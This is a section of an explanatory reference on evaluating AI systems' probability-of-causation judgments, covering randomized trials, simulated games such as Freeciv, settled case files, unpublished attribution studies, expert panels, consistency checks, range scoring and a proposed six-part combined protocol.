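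For drugs and other treatments, evaluators can ask an AI system for the chance of an illness with and without the treatment, then compare its answers with the rates in the two groups of a randomized trial it hasn't seen. This tests whether the system accurately estimates the two risks used to judge whether the treatment caused a given case.

The Brier score is a poor way to check these risk estimates when events are rare. Suppose the true risks are 4% with the drug and 1% without it, so the drug accounts for 75% of the risk among people who take it. If the system estimates the risk without the drug at 2%, that share falls to 50%, but the expected Brier score for people without the drug rises only from 0.0099 to 0.0100. Comparing predicted and observed case counts makes the error easier to detect. Among 2,000 people without the drug, the system's estimate implies about 40 cases, while the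 true risk would produce about 20.

The trial has to be randomized, because otherwise a system could state both groups' cancer rates perfectly and still attribute 42% of the risk, instead of none, to the harmless factory chemical described earlier.

Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, describe the same problem in forecasting. A forecaster who thinks masks save lives might still predict more Covid deaths if the government mandates masks than if it doesn't, because governments are more likely to impose a mandate when many people are dying. Karger and colleagues instead ask what would happen if the government imposed the policy immediately, with everything else the same. Questions for AI systems need similar wording, such as "if this patient had not taken the drug" rather than "among patients who don't take it".

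Scoring the two risks can't distinguish Plainville from Mixville, since the risks are 80% and 50% in both. It also doesn't test how the system uses the numbers. A system could get both risks exactly right, then subtract one from the other and give the patient 30% as the chance that X was the cause.

### Rerunning a simulated world

In a computer simulation, evaluators can remove X and see what happens. IARPA, the US intelligence agencies' research arm, used simulations to test how well hundreds of people judge what would have happened otherwise, because, as its *Intelligence Value* explains, nobody can rerun real history. In *Forecasting Counterfactuals in Uncontrolled Settings (FOCUS)*, IARPA noted that hardly anyone had measured the accuracy of such judgments, although analysts rely on them whenever they draw lessons from a failure.

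Quartz's *How individuals and companies can get better at making decisions* describes the first round. Thirty "superforecasters", people with outstanding records at predicting world events, answered 100 questions over a year about four simulations, including a pandemic and the strategy game Civilization V. For one question, they read a 57-page report on a game in which the Inca became the leading power, then judged whether the Inca would still have done so if the river around their capital had dried up at the start. The researchers ran the simulation many times with and without such changes to measure the average difference.

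Accuracy about what happened may not reliably predict accuracy about what would have happened. In *A Crowd of 'Crowds Within'* (Widmer, Summerville and colleagues, 2021), teams of three answered 18 "what if" questions each about simulated games. Giving more weight to members who had been accurate about the actual game made the teams' combined answers slightly worse. Including each member's earlier estimates along with the final ones improved them. The differences were tiny, so this is weak evidence, but it agrees with the wildfire results.

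*ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) describes a similar test for language models that uses the free strategy game Freeciv. A model reads a report on the game at turn 60 and predicts what will be true up to 210 turns later. For some questions, the researchers copy the saved game, change one thing in the copy, and continue both games. For example, they make a civilization a republic or give it 500 gold.

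On the ordinary questions, nine models had average Brier scores from 0.220 (GPT-5.1) to 0.313 (Gemini 2.5 Flash). Some did worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by always answering 50%. The models could read the reports almost perfectly, so the difficulty was in predicting. Newer models may do better.

Lee and colleagues also checked whether models react to the change itself or just to the word "if". Adding an empty condition barely altered Claude Opus 4.5's score (0.165, compared with 0.169 without it), but adding an actual change of government raised it to 0.360, so the model clearly responded to the content. If the researchers scored those answers against the changed game, as they describe for such questions, the model would have done better by answering 50% every time. They call this part of the benchmark a demonstration rather than a full test.

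These questions are about the future rather than an event that has already happened, so they don't test attribution. To test attribution with the game, an evaluator would show the model a complete game in which the civilization became a republic and later collapsed, ask whether it would have collapsed without the change of government, and then replay the game without that change.

It isn't obvious how the replay should handle luck. Lee and colleagues suggest playing the same position many times with different random numbers and scoring forecasts against the resulting frequencies. This works very well for checking the overall risks with and without X, but it doesn't show whether X caused the collapse in the original game. Reusing the original random numbers comes closer to answering the but-for question. In most games, though, one extra battle uses up a random number, so every later battle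 gets a different one, and the replay's luck soon differs for reasons unrelated to the change.

A simpler simulation would avoid this. The programmer could give each imaginary patient a fixed set of random numbers, one for each possible cause in each year, and simulate the patient's life with and without X using the same numbers. Evaluators would then know whether X caused each illness and could score a system's probabilities patient by patient. For yes-or-no answers, they could use what Hüyük and colleagues call the necessity inconsistency rate, the share of cases in which a model is wrong about whether X was necessary.

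The scores would still depend on which simulations the programmer chose. The best single answer is 50% if half of the test patients come from Plainville and half from Mixville, but 37.5% if they all come from Plainville. A system could become perfectly calibrated on such a test and still be badly calibrated about real drugs, because nobody knows the real-world mix. Evaluators should therefore include pairs of simulations that produce the same group data and check whether the system gives a range instead of a single number that reflects the programmer's choices.

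Success in a game also may not carry over to medicine or weather. Across 30 models, rankings on Freeciv questions correlated at only 0.43 with rankings on a benchmark of real-world forecasts.

### Cases that later evidence settles

Real cases are closer to what users ask about, and strong evidence occasionally settles one. A rash may return when the patient restarts the drug, or a genetic test may match the bacteria in a patient to those in a suspect food. An evaluator could give an AI system the case file from before that evidence arrived, ask for a probability, and score that probability against the later finding.

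Historians Gill, Trachtenberg and colleagues (2025) make a similar proposal in *Predicting the Past*. They suggest "retrodiction tournaments", in which experts predict what newly released documents show before reading them. Britain's National Archives withholds many government files for twenty years, so there is a steady supply of new releases. Gill and colleagues argue that stating a prediction in advance prevents hindsight bias, the tendency to believe afterwards that one knew the answer all along. They give the example of a historian who concluded that Britain's First World War debts to the United States had effectively ceased to matter in 1940. Later archival work found that the debts caused diplomatic tension for decades.

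However, archives mostly show what happened, and much less often what caused it. A company's old records might prove how much asbestos a man inhaled without showing whether he would have developed cancer anyway. Evaluators scoring a causal claim need evidence that distinguishes X from other possible causes, and few cases have it.

The cases where we do learn the true cause are also unusual. Imagine that 1,000 patients get a rash while taking a drug, and the drug caused 400 of the rashes. Doctors mostly restart a drug when they doubt it caused the rash, so they restart it for 50 of those 400 patients and for 250 of the other 600. Among the 300 patients who restarted, the drug had caused 17% of the rashes. A system that told all 1,000 patients "40%" would be perfectly calibrated, but a test on these 300 would make it look badly overconfident.

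Evaluators can partly correct for this by giving more weight to the kinds of cases that doctors rarely settle, such as severe reactions. This works only if doctors based their decisions on information in the file, not on unrecorded hunches. No weighting can represent patients whose doctors never restart the drug, including those who died.

The later evidence can also be wrong. If, as assumed earlier, a rash returns 80% of the time when the drug caused the first one and 5% of the time when it didn't, more than 20 of the 300 results would indicate the wrong answer. Evaluators should treat such a result as a probability rather than a certain answer.

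A model may have read the outcome of a published case during training, so new or unpublished records are safer. The evaluator must also remove every trace of the outcome from the file, including a later allergy warning or a title like "A case of drug-induced rash".

### Studies that nobody has published yet

In the days or weeks before World Weather Attribution publishes its study of a disaster, an evaluator could ask an AI system to predict the study's risk ratio. The system might give its 10th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 90th percentiles for the result, as Lee and colleagues require for quantities in their game. Over many studies, about 80% of the published ratios should fall between the lowest and highest of those numbers. Evaluators could do the same for drug trials that have finished but not yet reported results.

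The test is cheap. In *Evaluating strategic reasoning in forecasting agents*, a typical AI agent spent five or six minutes on a forecasting question, read 5 to 20 pages in full, and cost $0.15 to $0.50. The paper also compared agents that did their own searching with models that were given the research. Making the same comparison here would show whether a bad prediction came from poor searching or poor judgment.

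The evaluator has to specify the region, dates, threshold and comparison world before the study appears. Otherwise a system could lose points for failing to guess which definition the scientists would choose, a skill of little use to someone asking about a flood.

The main weakness is that the published ratio is an estimate and can be wrong. If a climate model's summers vary too little and the study reports a fraction of 95% where 68% would be right, a system that answers 95% scores higher than one that answers 68%. The test also covers only the events that researchers choose to study. A good score shows that a system can predict the field's findings, which is useful when a user asks about a day-old event.

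### Scoring against experts

Most existing tests on drug reactions use experts' judgments as the answer key. Karger and colleagues developed a more elaborate version, called reciprocal scoring, for questions that nobody can resolve. Forecasters score better the closer their answers are to the median answer of a separate group of good forecasters. If they expect that group to work hard and get close to the truth, their best strategy is to look for the truth themselves.

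To test the idea, the researchers used questions whose answers could later be checked. In June 2021, 1,284 people forecast ten quantities for the end of the month, such as Covid cases, oil prices and temperatures. The researchers promised one group prizes for accuracy and another prizes for matching a panel of superforecasters. A third group's prizes were random.

| Prize for | Median error, compared with the random group's average (lower is better) |
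|---|---|
| Accuracy | −0.53 |
| Matching the panel | −0.52 |
| Nothing (random draw) | −0.34 |

The superforecasters themselves scored −0.87. Rewarding people for matching the panel worked about as well as rewarding accuracy directly, though it did slightly worse on a second measure that used the whole range people gave for each quantity. Karger and colleagues then had two teams of a dozen strong forecasters predict each other's estimates of how 13 policies, or bundles of policies, would change US deaths from Covid.

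The experiment shows that people try harder when they have to match a good panel, but not that the panel is right about questions on which its members have never had feedback. Superforecasters earned their reputation by predicting events whose outcomes were later observed, and nobody can do that with the probability of causation because it is never observed. If every expert in Mixville assumes that X never prevents the event, they will all say 37.5%, even if the assumption is wrong, and so will a system that predicts their answers well.

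Forecasters can also agree without researching the question. Karger and colleagues imagine three of them, Anna, Bob and Charlie, who win a prize if they give the same estimate of deaths from pandemics over the next century. They can win by all saying zero. Bob and Charlie have a reason to research the question only if they know that Anna, or someone else in the group, always does. The risk is probably greater with a panel of language models, because they have learned from much of the same text and may share its mistakes.

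Panels are more useful for narrower questions that affect the answer and that the experts have the knowledge to judge. Pharmacologists can judge whether a drug could plausibly prevent the illness in some patients, and epidemiologists can judge whether a study's subjects resemble the user.

### Checking a system's answers against each other

Some errors show up without any answer key because two of a system's answers can't both be right. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) lists several rules that probabilities must obey, and most of them carry over to attribution:

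| Rule | Example for attribution |
|---|---|
| A claim and its opposite add up to 100% | "The rash would not have happened without the drug" and "it would have happened anyway" |
| Rewording doesn't change the probability | "Would he have had this cancer by now without asbestos?" and the same question in medical language |
| If one claim implies another, it can't be more probable | "Without warming, the peak would have been below 37°C" implies "it would have been below 38°C" |
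| The chances of two claims add up to the chance of both plus the chance of at least one | "Asbestos was necessary" and "smoking was necessary" |

If a system puts the risk at 4% with X and 1% without it, and assumes there is no confounding, it can't consistently put the probability of causation at 40%, because those risks imply a lower bound of 75%. Its answer also shouldn't change when the user rewrites the same risks as counts of patients.

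A scoring rule would penalize correct answers if it required the probabilities for asbestos and smoking to add up to 100%. It would also do so if it treated "the drug caused it" and "it would have happened anyway" as opposites without specifying a date, because both are true if the drug made the illness start sooner.

Consistency is much easier to achieve than accuracy. A system that answered 50% to every question would obey all four rules in the table. Chang likewise acknowledges that a model whose reasoning is wrong but consistent will pass the check on whether its label follows from its reasoning. Failing a check is therefore more informative than passing it, because a failure proves that at least one answer is wrong.

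### Scoring a range

When group data give only a range for the probability that X caused the event, an evaluator can still check whether an answer states the correct range. The evaluator can make up the risks, state which assumptions hold, and compute the bounds exactly. For the two towns' risks, the correct answer is 37.5% to 62.5%, or exactly 37.5% if the question adds that X never prevents the event.

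Checking whether the system's range contains the true probability isn't enough, because "between 0% and 100%" always does. The score needs to penalize two mistakes separately, leaving out values that are possible and including values that aren't:

| Answer | Possible values left out | Impossible values included |
|---|---|---|
| 37.5% to 62.5% | None | None |
| Exactly 37.5% | 25 points | None |
| 0% to 100% | None | 75 points |
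| 30% to 60% | 2.5 points | 7.5 points |

Leaving out possible values is usually worse than giving too wide a range, because it gives the user false certainty. But a system that always gives a very wide range isn't much help either. Adding the scores for these two errors together would hide which problem a system has.

Varying one fact at a time shows whether a system bases its range on the right facts. The range should stay the same if the trial becomes ten times larger with the same results, and should change if a gene test reveals who is at risk. A system that narrows its range for the larger trial is treating the range as a confidence interval.

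Because the evaluator supplies the risks and the assumptions, this test doesn't measure whether a system would find the right risks for a real drug or notice that an assumption fails. It does cover a step that the other tests mostly skip, and evaluators can generate thousands of new questions with almost no effort.

### A combined test

The following protocol is this reference's own proposal, and nobody has tried it yet. It has six parts because each test above misses something that another can detect.

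| Part | What the system does | What evaluators score | What remains unmeasured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risks | States the chance of an event with and without X for a new randomized trial | Gap between each stated risk and the observed frequency, and the error in the resulting risk ratio | Which individuals X affected |
| Ranges | Turns given risks and assumptions into a probability or a range | Possible values left out and impossible values included | Whether the assumptions hold in real life |
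| Simulated patients | Judges cases in simulations that record what happens with and without X | Brier score and calibration, case by case | Whether the skill carries over to real cases |
| Settled cases | Judges real case files from before the decisive evidence | Agreement with that evidence, weighted for how often such cases get settled | Cases that no evidence ever settles |
| Upcoming studies | Predicts the results of attribution studies before publication | How often the published ratio falls within the stated limits | Whether the studies are right |
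| Consistency | Answers the same question in several forms, and again after a user pushes back without new evidence | Number and size of the contradictions | Whether consistent answers are true |

Experts check that the case files and assumptions are realistic, and they judge whether the wording of an answer matches its probability. No part of the scoring uses their own probability estimates as the answer key.

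Calibration results are less reliable when there are fewer cases. If a perfectly calibrated system says 70% in 200 cases, the observed share will usually fall between 64% and 76% by chance. With 50 cases, the range widens to between 57% and 83%. Simulations can supply thousands of cases, but there may be only a few dozen settled ones, so evaluators should publish the uncertainty along with the score.

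Evaluators should also test two simple programs on the parts that ask for a probability of causation. One always answers 50%, and the other always reports the fraction of risk. A system that can't beat both on the simulated patients and the settled cases adds nothing beyond arithmetic. The second program will do very well if X never prevents an event in the simulations, so a very high score for it would suggest that the evaluators built too many simulations of that kind.

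A single overall score would be a mistake, because a system could make up for misjudging real patients by being good at arithmetic. Developers could instead set a minimum score for each part. The settled cases and the ranges matter most for a system that answers medical questions, while the upcoming studies matter more for one that answers questions about last week's storm.

The protocol awards no points for choosing a number inside a range that the evidence can't narrow. If a sound trial shows only that the probability that a drug caused Juanita's diabetes is between 33% and 100%, one system may tell her 40% and another 80%, and no evaluator can tell which is closer to the true probability. Both should lose points for not reporting the full range.
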